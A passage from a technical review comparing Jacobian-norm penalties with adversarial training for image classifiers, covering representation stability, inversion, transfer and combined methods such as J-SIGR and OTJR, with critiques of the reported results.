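| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Compare the cloud of clean representations with the cloud of attacked ones, ignoring which picture each point came from |
| Inversion | Search for a picture whose activations match a given set |
| Transfer | Train a new readout on h for a different task |

Activation size depends on an arbitrary scale. Dividing h by 10 and multiplying W by 10 makes the activations ten times smaller but leaves every logit unchanged. This rescaling doesn't affect normalised displacement or neighbour recovery, and it doesn't affect MMD if its distance scale is set relative to the data.

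The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between clean and attacked representations can be zero even when every predicted label is wrong. This would happen if an attack made every picture swap representations with a picture of another class, because the set of representations would stay the same. Displacement and neighbour recovery would reveal the swap.

### Smaller activations, less protection

Le and colleagues measured the average activation of each channel in the penultimate layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, on clean images and on the same images after 20 PGD steps. PGD training and the Jacobian penalty both reduced the activations compared with ordinary training, and the penalty generally reduced them more. Yet the penalised network was less than half as robust as the PGD-trained one under AutoAttack.

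Le and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the claim in a 2021 paper by Bai and colleagues that suppressing channel activations generally makes networks robust. A good defence may reduce activations, but small activations are not enough to make a network robust.

The penalty may shrink h for the same reason it can shrink the logits without moving the decision boundary. If W stays the same, halving h halves J and cuts the squared Frobenius penalty to a quarter. The smaller activations therefore fit the earlier hypothesis that the penalised network has smaller logits overall. They do not confirm it, because a larger W could compensate, and Le and colleagues do not report the size of W or the logits.

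The difference between clean and attacked activations is more informative than their size. In further plots, Le and colleagues found that several forms of adversarial training brought attacked activations closer to clean ones, although activations generally stayed large, especially with PGD training. But channel averages can also hide an attack's effect, because a channel's average stays the same if the attack raises its activation on half the images and lowers it equally on the other half.

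### Layer-by-layer gradient ratios

Le and colleagues also compared how strongly clean and attacked pictures pull on the weights of each layer. For the weights θᵢ of layer i, they computed the average of

‖∇_θᵢ L(x + δ)‖ / ‖∇_θᵢ L(x)‖

The penalised network had higher ratios than the PGD-trained one, and the ratios in its middle layers were mostly close to 1. Le and colleagues interpret a low ratio as a sign that the model emphasises perturbations more. They conclude that a network learns the meaningful pixels of a picture through adversarial training, which adjusts every layer accordingly, while the penalty reduces the gradients regardless of the attack.

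The ratio depends heavily on how confident the network is. For the readout, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is (p − y)hᵀ, whose Frobenius norm is ‖p − y‖ ‖h‖. With two classes and activations of constant length, the ratio is simply the attacked error in probability divided by the clean one:

| Probability of the correct class, clean | Attacked | Ratio | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
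| 0.999 | 0.99 | 10 | no |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 8 | no |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | yes |

The only attack that succeeds has the lowest ratio. Averaging over images makes this problem worse, because a few very confident predictions can produce ratios large enough to dominate the average.

A high ratio can also mean that the attack worked well, since a misclassified picture has a large error in probability. The penalised network's higher ratios may therefore partly reflect its lower robustness. A PGD-trained network is trained to reduce the loss on attacked pictures, so a lower ratio for that network would not be surprising, whichever pixels it uses.

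Attacks enlarge the gradient of the loss with respect to the input by similar factors in both networks, as reported in the section on decision boundaries.

These ratios cannot support the claim about meaningful pixels, because they measure only the sizes of weight gradients. A map of the input gradient would be more relevant. In the ImageNet comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the loss-input gradients of the gradient-penalised network followed edges as closely as those of the adversarially trained one. The comparison used a different penalty and architecture, but it shows that a defence can make input gradients follow visible features without using attacks during training.

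The other half of the claim, that the penalty acts regardless of the attack, is true by construction, since the penalty's formula does not include the attack. Le and colleagues also interpret the ratios inconsistently. When they discuss their own method, which combines the two defences, they treat ratios close to 1 as a sign of good balance.

### Stability and accuracy on MNIST

A direct test of stability is to attack a picture and measure how far its representation moves. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) did this for 48 small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three had ordinary training, and the other 45 had adversarial training, with three random seeds for each combination of three single-step attacks and five attack budgets. None of the networks was trained with a Jacobian penalty.

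The three attacks use the same gradient g but scale it differently. FGSM changes every pixel by ε. The L2 attack divides g by its Euclidean length and multiplies by ε. The third attack, labelled l∞ in the paper, divides g by its largest absolute entry, so only the pixel with the largest derivative changes by the full ε and the others change proportionally less. This scaled-gradient attack is much weaker than FGSM, although both have the same L-infinity limit. At ε = 16/255, the absolute changes to all pixels in a picture added up to an average of 28.2 for FGSM and 5.0 for the scaled-gradient attack.

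The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost at that budget, or at an L2 budget of 1.

| Attack used in training | Loss under FGSM | Loss under L2 attack | Loss under scaled-gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| FGSM | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| L2 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| Scaled gradient | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |

The FGSM-trained network was the most stable of the three defended networks, and the scaled-gradient network was the least. Averaged over all three attacks, the scaled-gradient network had the largest normalised displacement (0.153) and the lowest neighbour recovery (55%). It nevertheless looks the most robust if each network faces only the attack it trained on, losing 8.9 points compared with 18.6 and 22.0 for the other two.

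Ismalej and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy and representational stability can rank the same defences in opposite ways. In this case the rankings disagree because the networks were not all tested against the same attack. Even the undefended network lost only 12.7 points under the scaled-gradient attack. When all the networks face the same attack, the scaled-gradient network also loses the most accuracy of the defended networks. This holds for each of the three attacks at budgets of 8/255 and above. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of ranking agree when the networks face common attacks.

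Accuracy and stability measure different things, because a representation can move less than it would in an undefended network and still cross the decision boundary. Under FGSM at the largest budget, 32/255, normalised displacement was 0.414 in the undefended network, 0.300 in the scaled-gradient network and 0.206 in the FGSM-trained network. The corresponding losses in accuracy were 85.6, 72.1 and 32.6 percentage points. The scaled-gradient network thus achieved 55% of the FGSM-trained network's reduction in displacement, but only 25% of its reduction in lost accuracy.

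Ismalej and colleagues reduced the 64 penultimate activations to three coordinates with M-PHATE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, before measuring distances, which may also affect the figures. For the scaled-gradient network under its own attack at 16/255, neighbour recovery was 83.7% in the three coordinates but 100% in the original activations, so the reduction can make representations appear unstable.

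M-PHATE may also hide differences between networks. It links each clean picture to its attacked version, and the strength of the link depends on the distance between them relative to the average distance for all such pairs. A pair at the average distance therefore gets a strength of 0.37 in every network, however far the attack moved the activations. The original activations are probably safer for comparing defences.

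### Inverting a representation

Displacement measures how far an attack can move a representation, while inversion means finding a picture that produces a given representation. Many different pictures usually fit, because the penultimate layer has far fewer values than the picture. A standard ResNet-50, for example, reduces the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture to 2,048.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested which of these pictures an optimiser finds. They took a source picture x₁ and a target picture x₂, and changed the source to reduce

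‖h(x′) − h(x₂)‖₂

The search starts at x′ = x₁ and uses the gradient of this distance with respect to the pixels. It never compares the pixels with the target's, so any resemblance to the target must come from the representation.

On ImageNet, adversarially trained networks produced pictures that resembled the target in high-level features. Pictures from ordinary networks often still looked more like the source. Ordinary networks also failed to produce meaningful images when the process started from random noise instead of a source picture. Two pictures that look different to a person can therefore have nearly the same representation in an ordinary network.

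The Jacobian of the representation explains part of this. To move h from h(x₁) to h(x₂), the picture must change by at least

‖h(x₂) − h(x₁)‖₂ / max ‖J_h‖₂

where the maximum is over the path from x₁ to the new picture. If the two representations are 30 units apart and J_h can stretch a change 100-fold, a change of length 0.3 may be enough, which a person might not notice. If J_h can stretch it only tenfold, the change must have a length of at least 3.

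The same bound applies to a network with a Jacobian penalty, so inversion might also need larger changes there, provided the penalty reduces J_h relative to the distances between representations. Shrinking h would reduce both and leave the bound unchanged. The bound also covers only the size of the change, and a large change could still look like noise, so it is uncertain whether penalised networks would produce recognisable pictures.

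Engstrom and colleagues' evidence is visual, like most of the evidence on perceptually aligned gradients. It shows a clear difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but does not establish that the resemblance comes from adversarial training in particular rather than from robustness in general.

### Transfer to new tasks

Developers often reuse ImageNet networks for tasks with less data. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) notes that developers commonly start object detectors and image-segmentation systems from ImageNet weights. In fixed-feature transfer, the developer freezes the hidden layers and trains only a new readout. In full-network transfer, the developer continues training all the layers. Fixed-feature transfer is the cleaner test of a representation because h cannot change to suit the new task.

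Adversarial training usually lowers ImageNet accuracy, but Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that the resulting robust models often did better than ordinary ones on a standard collection of new classification tasks. They regard this as consistent with the hypothesis that robustness improves feature representations. Their result concerns accuracy on ordinary images from the new tasks. The network may not stay robust on those tasks, since the new readout may rely on features that are easy to attack.

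*Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) offers a different explanation, based on regularisation. It splits a network into a feature extractor and a final layer, and proves that a Jacobian penalty on the whole network restricts the set of feature extractors training can select. A larger penalty makes this set smaller. The paper uses a distance between the old and new tasks' data that depends on the set, and a smaller set gives a smaller distance. On this account, any regulariser that restricts the extractor enough could help transfer, and adversarial training would be one example.

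The theorem assumes that the norm of the final layer, the readout, stays above a minimum. Otherwise, training could satisfy the penalty by shrinking only the readout and leave the extractor unrestricted, much as in the examples of rescaled logits. A smaller distance also does not guarantee good transfer. An extractor that gives every image the same activations would make the two tasks look identical, but no readout could then tell the images apart.

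Matching Jacobians can also help transfer. In *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018), a small untrained network learns to classify indoor scenes while matching the Jacobian of a larger ImageNet network. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-100, stronger penalties on the Jacobian norm gave better accuracy on images with random noise, even when accuracy without noise was lower. The two experiments used different networks, so they do not show how well a penalised network's own features transfer.

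### Penalising only up to the representation

Protecting the old readout makes little sense if a developer plans to replace it. A penalty on the logit Jacobian J = WJ_h also leaves much of the representation unconstrained. A WideResNet-34-10 has 640 penultimate channels, but with ten classes the readout responds to at most ten independent directions among them. The activations could vary steeply with the input along the other 630 without affecting J, and a new readout might use those directions. Adversarial training has the same limitation because its loss depends only on the logits.

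Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, therefore penalise only the layers up to h. Their starting point is a bound on the L2 distance to the decision boundary:

1. Without biases, the lead of the correct class c over class k is (W_c − W_k)·h(x), where W_c and W_k are rows of the readout.
2. A perturbation δ can move h by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the largest spectral norm of J_h in the allowed region.
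3. That movement can lower the lead by at most ‖W_c − W_k‖₂ times its length.

For the label to change to k, the lead must fall to zero, so

‖δ‖₂ ≥ cos θ · ‖h(x)‖₂ / max ‖J_h‖₂

where θ is the angle between h(x) and W_c − W_k. The new readout determines this angle, but the other two quantities depend only on the representation.

Penalising the maximum of ‖J_h‖₂ directly would take a lot of computation, so the three authors first replace the maximum with the value at x, then bound that value by the product of the spectral norms of the hidden layers' weight matrices, and penalise the sum of the squares of those norms. This penalty no longer depends on the input image. It can also be large when J_h is small, as in the earlier example of separately penalised layers.

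If the penalty excludes the readout, the network can also lower the penalty without changing the bound. For example, dividing the last hidden layer's weights by 10 shrinks h and its Jacobian J_h together, and the readout can grow tenfold to compensate. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan recognise that a readout can undo such rescaling, but their penalty does not include the size of h.

In practice, the method did better than these objections suggest. It was compared with an older penalty that includes the readout. On a toy problem with four points, the older penalty mostly shrank the readout and hardly moved the decision boundary, while the new one widened the margin. On MNIST, the new penalty increased the distance to adversarial examples more and reduced accuracy less. This advantage remained when the readout was replaced with a new one trained on the frozen activations, and accuracy was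 then no lower than with no penalty. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two penalties performed about equally well.

In the transfer experiment, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was given a new readout trained for CIFAR-10, and its hidden layers were adjusted only minimally. All the versions reached about 96% clean accuracy, but the average distance to adversarial examples was substantially larger when the ImageNet training had included the penalty. Adding a penalty during the CIFAR-10 training usually reduced the distance. The best combination was to penalise during ImageNet training and not afterwards, and a similar pattern appeared with pictures of dogs, flowers and indoor scenes.

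Self-supervised learning, in which a network learns its representation without labels, benefited less. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 became only slightly more robust, mainly on the images closest to the decision boundary.

All these distances come from the Tangent Attack, a black-box method that looks for the nearest point with a different label. It does not use the model's gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort its results, but the distances are only upper bounds. The paper calls for a thorough comparison with adversarial training. There is some reason for caution about the outcome, since Roth and colleagues found that penalising the spectral norm of every weight matrix gave little protection against PGD on CIFAR-10.

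### Jacobians that line up with the training data

A penalty on the input Jacobian J can change which input direction the network responds to. In a ReLU network, the output at x is f(x) = Jx + b, where J is evaluated at x and b is the combined effect of the biases. Any part of J's rows orthogonal to x adds nothing to Jx but increases J's Frobenius norm, so the penalty favours removing it.

In the two-dimensional example, this turns w = (3, −4) into (0.8, 0.4), which gives the same lead but, as calculated earlier, a much larger margin.

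Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, prove a general version. They call a dataset sparse, relative to a type of model, if the model can change its loss on each example independently while keeping this alignment. If ‖J‖_F² + ‖b‖² is limited at every training example of such a dataset, the loss is lowest only when J = cxᵀ, where c is a vector with one entry per class, so every row of J is a multiple of the example x. The resulting classifier is also the most robust at the training examples among locally linear models whose bias terms are limited. The limit on bias excludes classifiers that give the same answer everywhere, which no attack could change.

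With such a Jacobian, small changes affect the logits only along x, the direction that makes the whole picture brighter or darker. The network acts as a set of templates, one for each training picture. Its gradients would look exactly like the pictures because it had memorised them, not because it had learned features such as edges or objects. Walker and colleagues found that alignment weakened as they added data augmentation on MNIST and strengthened as they enlarged the network on a fixed amount of CIFAR-10 data. The theory therefore applies least to large, heavily augmented image collections.

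Walker and colleagues link alignment to hidden layers through grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. A common explanation for the delay is that the hidden features barely change at first. Their method, GrokAlign, penalises the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. The table gives the number of epochs before the network generalised, averaged over ten random starts.

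| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 148 | 97 |
| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 101 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 2,070 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 1,170 |
| Modular addition | 265 | 166 |

An epoch with a Jacobian penalty takes longer, up to about twice as long in Hoffman and colleagues' tests, so the savings on XOR and modular addition might disappear if training were measured in hours instead of epochs. The other three savings are too large to disappear this way. Hoffman and colleagues also found that accuracy with small subsets of MNIST improved when they combined the Jacobian penalty with weight decay and dropout.

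The faster learning suggests that the penalty makes hidden features change sooner, but the number of epochs is only indirect evidence of this. Walker and colleagues proved that, once a network has memorised its training data, a certain kind of change in alignment implies that its features are changing. They did not prove that the new features are more robust or would transfer better. The paper's main attack experiment used kernel machines rather than neural networks. With no Jacobian penalty, starting these machines from the covariance of the data lowered the success rate of PGD attacks from 71.6% to 68.3% and accuracy from 84.9% to 83.2%.

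### A balanced experiment

The experiments on representations discussed here do not compare the two defences on the same measure. Engstrom and colleagues inverted the representations of adversarially trained networks, and Salman and colleagues measured how accurate such networks are on new tasks. The transfer test with a penalty measured robustness rather than accuracy, and it penalised the weights, not the Jacobian at training images.

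A balanced experiment could start from the Swin-B networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, whose clean accuracies are within 0.6 points of each other. Because adversarial training gave the more robust network, a further adversarially trained network with a smaller budget should match the penalised one under AutoAttack. Another network with a Frobenius penalty on J_h would show whether it helps to regularise the representation directly. Each network would then go through the same tests:

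- Displacement and neighbour recovery, measured on the original activations under identical L2 and L-infinity attacks.
- Inversion from the same pairs of source and target pictures, with the same number of steps. People who do not know which network produced a picture would choose whether it looks more like the source or the target.
- Fixed-feature transfer to the same new tasks, with an ordinary readout and with both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

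If a network trained with Jacobian regularisation matched an equally robust adversarially trained network on inversion and transfer, robustness itself would be the likely cause of the better representations. If it did worse, training on adversarial examples would improve the representations in some way that keeping the gradient small does not.

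## Training with both defences at once

A developer can use both defences by adding the Jacobian penalty to the loss on the attacked picture:

L(x + δ, y) + λ‖J(x)‖_F²

Here δ is the perturbation found by the training attack, and the penalty is still computed at the unaltered image x. In published tests, this simple sum helped most when the adversarial training was weak. Le and colleagues used AutoAttack to test a more elaborate combination. Compared with the best adversarial training in the same study, it gained about half a point on CIFAR-10, just over one point on CIFAR-100 and nothing on Tiny-ImageNet.

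### Why the losses might help or hinder each other

The attack searches the neighbourhood of x and returns one point, while the penalty limits the slope at x in every direction. As the earlier examples of loss curves showed, the penalty acts on a hump that a single-step attack steps over, and a multi-step attack can find a rise that the penalty misses because the loss is flat at x. PGD can find both kinds of rise, so the penalty has less to add to PGD training than to FGSM training.

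Minimising the loss for one defence can also lower the loss for the other. In their MNIST experiments, Wu and Li minimised only the clean loss plus a Jacobian penalty, and the loss on attacked images fell too. But this overlap means part of the penalty repeats what adversarial training already does.

The two losses can push the size of the logits in opposite directions. Take the linear example with w = (3, −4) and an L2 budget of 0.1, where the attack halves the correct class's lead. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the best factor for scaling the logits is 0.675 without the attack and 0.445 with it, because larger logits reduce cross-entropy less when the lead is smaller. The correct class's probability on the clean picture drops from 0.663 to 0.609, but the boundary is still 0.2 away, so the penalty helps only if training also changes the direction of w.

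The penalty might also weaken the training attack by changing the gradient's direction. A network that is flat at x and curved nearby gives PGD a poor starting direction, so the developer may train on weaker examples. The penalty could instead strengthen the attack, since a network that stays flat over the whole region is easier to attack in a few steps.

### Simple sums with weak adversarial training

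The early DeepFool tests by Jakubovitz and Giryes showed the most striking departure from a simple sum of the two defences' effects. On CIFAR-10, weak adversarial training barely changed the DeepFool distance by itself, but adding it to the Jacobian penalty increased that distance by about three quarters. Perhaps the flatter network made the adversarial training examples more harmful, or DeepFool became less effective.

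Hoffman and colleagues combined the Jacobian penalty with FGSM training in which the largest step was about a third of the usual 8/255. On MNIST, the combination was more robust than either defence alone against both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

The mixed PGD results on CIFAR-10 came from reusing the MNIST settings, and tuning them for CIFAR-10 might have improved the results. These experiments support adding a penalty to weak single-step training, but they did not test it with PGD training at a standard budget.

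### J-SIGR

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Jacobian norm with selective input gradient regularization for interpretable adversarial defense*, describe a method called J-SIGR. It combines two derivative penalties and trains on pictures with random noise instead of adversarial examples:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the picture and compute the gradient of the network's output there.
2. Turn this gradient into a saliency map, using an adaptor layer and a discriminator as in JARN.
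3. Penalise the squared loss-input gradient, but only at pixel values where the map is below a threshold.
4. Add the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the clean picture. Both penalties have a weight of 0.5.

The aim is to let the network respond to the important parts of a picture while suppressing its response to the rest. Liu and colleagues also tested a Jacobian penalty with ordinary adversarial training. The table combines results from two experiments with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where PGD took seven steps at 8/255.

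| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 46.4% | 39.1% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | – | 62% | 54% |
| Gradient penalty and layer-wise Jacobian penalty | – | 66% | 57% |
| J-SIGR | 90.1% | 57.6% | 53.7% |

Adding the Jacobian penalty to adversarial training appears to gain 15 points under PGD and match the full J-SIGR method. But Liu and colleagues give the combined result as 0.54 ± 0.11, an uncertainty of 11 points if both numbers use the same scale. In the same experiment, they report much smaller layer Jacobians for the undefended network than for either defended one, the opposite of what a Jacobian penalty should do.

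The comparison with other defences also wrongly lists J-SIGR at 57.6% under PGD, ahead of JARN at 51.8%, but 57.6% is J-SIGR's FGSM score in the table above. The JARN figure matches the one Chan and colleagues reported for JARN with FGSM training under ten PGD steps, whereas J-SIGR was tested with seven.

J-SIGR also shows a strong sign of gradient masking. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy stopped falling once the attack budget reached 0.5, and their plot shows it still above 45%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with that budget can turn every picture the same shade of grey, and no classifier could then label more than a tenth of CIFAR-10 correctly. By the checks of Carlini and colleagues, the levelling-off means that the attack failed, although Liu and colleagues interpret it as evidence of real robustness.

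Liu and colleagues ran neither AutoAttack nor a gradient-free attack on these networks. Even a long PGD attack can overstate robustness considerably; one of the single-step methods that Mehouachi and Jabari tested scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. J-SIGR's 53.7% is therefore weak evidence that it outperforms adversarial training.

### OTJR: choosing the penalty's direction

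Le and colleagues argue that simply adding the two losses wastes information. The usual estimate of the Jacobian penalty uses a random direction in logit space, although the training attack has found a direction in which the logits move easily. Their method, optimal transport with Jacobian regularisation (OTJR), uses the attack to choose the direction.

It starts from the Wasserstein distance, the lowest total cost of moving one set of points onto another. Here the two sets are the clean and attacked logits of a training batch. Finding the cheapest pairing is hard in many dimensions but easy in one, where it is enough to sort both sets and pair them in order. The sliced Wasserstein distance exploits this:

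1. Run ten PGD steps on each picture in the batch, then compute the clean and attacked logits.
2. Draw a random direction and project both sets of logits onto it, which gives each picture one clean number and one attacked number.
3. Sort the two lists and pair the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. Add the cost of closing the gaps to the distance.
4. For each attacked picture, record the movement along the random direction that would take it to its partner.
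5. Repeat with 32 random directions for CIFAR-10 or 128 for CIFAR-100. Add up each picture's movements and rescale the sum to length one, which gives a direction σᵢ.

The full loss for a batch is

Σᵢ [ L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) + λ_J ‖σᵢᵀJ(xᵢ)‖² ] + λ_SW · SW

where SW is the sliced Wasserstein distance. Minimising SW pulls the attacked logits towards the clean ones, as the second term of TRADES does, but for the batch as a whole rather than picture by picture.

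An advantage of the chosen direction is that the penalty comes close to the squared spectral norm when the pairing matches each attacked picture with its own clean version. This follows from the earlier link between PGD and power iteration. With this pairing, σ points roughly from the attacked logits back to the clean ones. To first order, the attack moved the logits by Jδ, so σᵀJ is roughly parallel to δᵀJᵀJ, the result of one round of power iteration.

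For J = diag(3, 1) and an attack along (1, 1), the penalty is 8.2, close to the maximum of 9. A random direction gives 5 on average.

Sorting does not always pair a picture with itself. Suppose two pictures have clean values of 1 and 4 along some direction, and the attack moves them to 3 and 0. Sorting pairs the attacked 3 with the other picture's clean 4, so the recorded movement from attacked to clean is one unit up, although the picture's own clean value is two units down. Using the difference between each picture's own clean and attacked logits would avoid this mismatch without sorting, but Le and colleagues do not report that variant.

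### Where OTJR's gains come from

Le and colleagues also trained networks with the Wasserstein term but no Jacobian penalty. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the standard deviation over three runs for the CIFAR datasets, and clean accuracy in brackets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 45.77 ± 0.07% (86.54%) | 23.28 ± 0.01% (59.77%) | 8.98 ± 0.16% (33.81%) |
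| TRADES | 52.06 ± 0.15% (84.71%) | 27.15 ± 0.09% (57.46%) | 8.28 ± 0.09% (35.91%) |
| Wasserstein term only | 51.97 ± 0.06% (84.26%) | 24.35 ± 0.29% (57.69%) | 8.72 ± 0.14% (37.05%) |
| OTJR | 52.57 ± 0.12% (84.01%) | 28.36 ± 0.10% (58.20%) | 8.91 ± 0.08% (37.97%) |

On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein term accounts for 6.2 of the 6.8 points that OTJR gains over PGD training. On CIFAR-100, the Jacobian penalty accounts for four of the five points gained. On Tiny-ImageNet, OTJR and PGD training are equally robust, but OTJR's clean accuracy is more than four points higher.

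The penalty helps most against L2 attacks, as it did when used alone. Under L2-PGD, adding it to the Wasserstein term raised accuracy from 61.08% to 63.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.37% to 43.13% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain is surprisingly large for a penalty weight of 0.001. Perhaps the Wasserstein-only network had trained poorly, since it scored almost the same under AutoAttack as an older transport-based method that was slow to converge on this dataset.

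That older method is Sinkhorn adversarial training, which Bouniot and colleagues proposed in 2021. It also pulls the two sets of logits together, but it approximates the Wasserstein distance by blurring the pairing instead of projecting onto lines. Le and colleagues used it to test simple addition, with the penalty along a random direction:

| Training | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
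|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn training | 50.73 ± 0.20% | 24.32 ± 0.05% |
| Sinkhorn training and random penalty | 51.15 ± 0.37% | 23.79 ± 0.42% |

The penalty appears to help on one dataset and hurt on the other, but with three runs per method, both differences could be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, the combination also lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy, even though both versions had 400 epochs of training instead of the usual 100. Le and colleagues believe the penalty made it harder for Sinkhorn training to converge.

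Le and colleagues conclude that adding a penalty in random directions can hold training back, and that choosing the direction solves the problem. But OTJR differs from the Sinkhorn combination in both the transport method and the penalty's direction. They do not test the sliced Wasserstein term with a random penalty, so OTJR's gain on CIFAR-100 could come from the chosen direction or from any Jacobian penalty that does not hold training back. Choosing the direction did help when they used the penalty without adversarial training, but only by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and one point on CIFAR-100.

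Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains, because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack and 20-step PGD steadily reduced OTJR's accuracy as the budget grew, to 0.00% at 128/255. J-SIGR's reported accuracy was still above 45% at about the same budget.

### Are the gains worth the cost?

OTJR's lead over TRADES is 0.51 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on CIFAR-100. Both leads are several times the standard deviation between runs, so random starts probably don't explain them. Choices about training matter more, as Le and colleagues' tuning results on CIFAR-10 show:

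| λ_J | λ_SW | Random directions | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 64 | 32 | 84.53% | 52.41% |
| 0.01 | 64 | 32 | 84.75% | 52.13% |
| 0.05 | 64 | 32 | 82.82% | 52.00% |
| 0.002 | 32 | 32 | 85.47% | 52.23% |
| 0.002 | 72 | 32 | 83.19% | 53.04% |
| 0.002 | 64 | 16 | 81.47% | 51.82% |
| 0.002 | 64 | 64 | 85.79% | 51.83% |

Robust accuracy varies by 1.2 points across these seven settings, more than twice OTJR's lead over TRADES, and three of them score below TRADES. The original TRADES model on RobustBench, which has the same architecture, beats OTJR on both clean and robust accuracy. Le and colleagues did not use early stopping. Early stopping would add no training time and might shrink or reverse OTJR's lead on CIFAR-10.

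Raising λ_J from 0.002 to 0.05 slightly lowered robustness, to about the level reached with the Wasserstein term alone. Le and colleagues attribute this to the penalty's effect on the gradients used to build the training attacks. That is possible, but they did not measure how strong those attacks were. At the usual weight, 50 PGD steps lowered test accuracy only about a point more than ten steps did, so a ten-step attack still works reasonably well at that weight. Clean accuracy also fell at λ_J = 0.05, which suggests a simpler explanation, that the penalty had begun to interfere with learning the labels.

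OTJR took 18.02 minutes per epoch on CIFAR-100, about 10% longer than TRADES and 46% longer than PGD training. The extra time over TRADES is reasonable for a gain of 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, if the gain remains with early stopping. The evidence does not justify the extra time for CIFAR-10.

OTJR can also work with other improvements to adversarial training. Le and colleagues used TRADES as the adversarial loss within OTJR and combined it with two methods that use a second model during training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 28.80% to 29.79% with adversarial weight perturbation, and from 29.34% to 29.64% with LBGAT. They do not report how much these results vary between runs, so the smaller gain in particular is uncertain.

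### Combinations since 2025

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used AutoAttack to test PGD training with a Jacobian penalty simply added to the loss. The nearest recent result is the GradAlign score in Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, which was 2.5 points below that of PGD training. But GradAlign adds its penalty to single-step training, so the score does not show what a penalty would add to multi-step training.

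*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* uses its regularised objective instead of an attack. On MNIST, training with this objective shrank the output vectors in the paper's low-rank approximation of the network by two orders of magnitude, though smaller logits could account for part of this.
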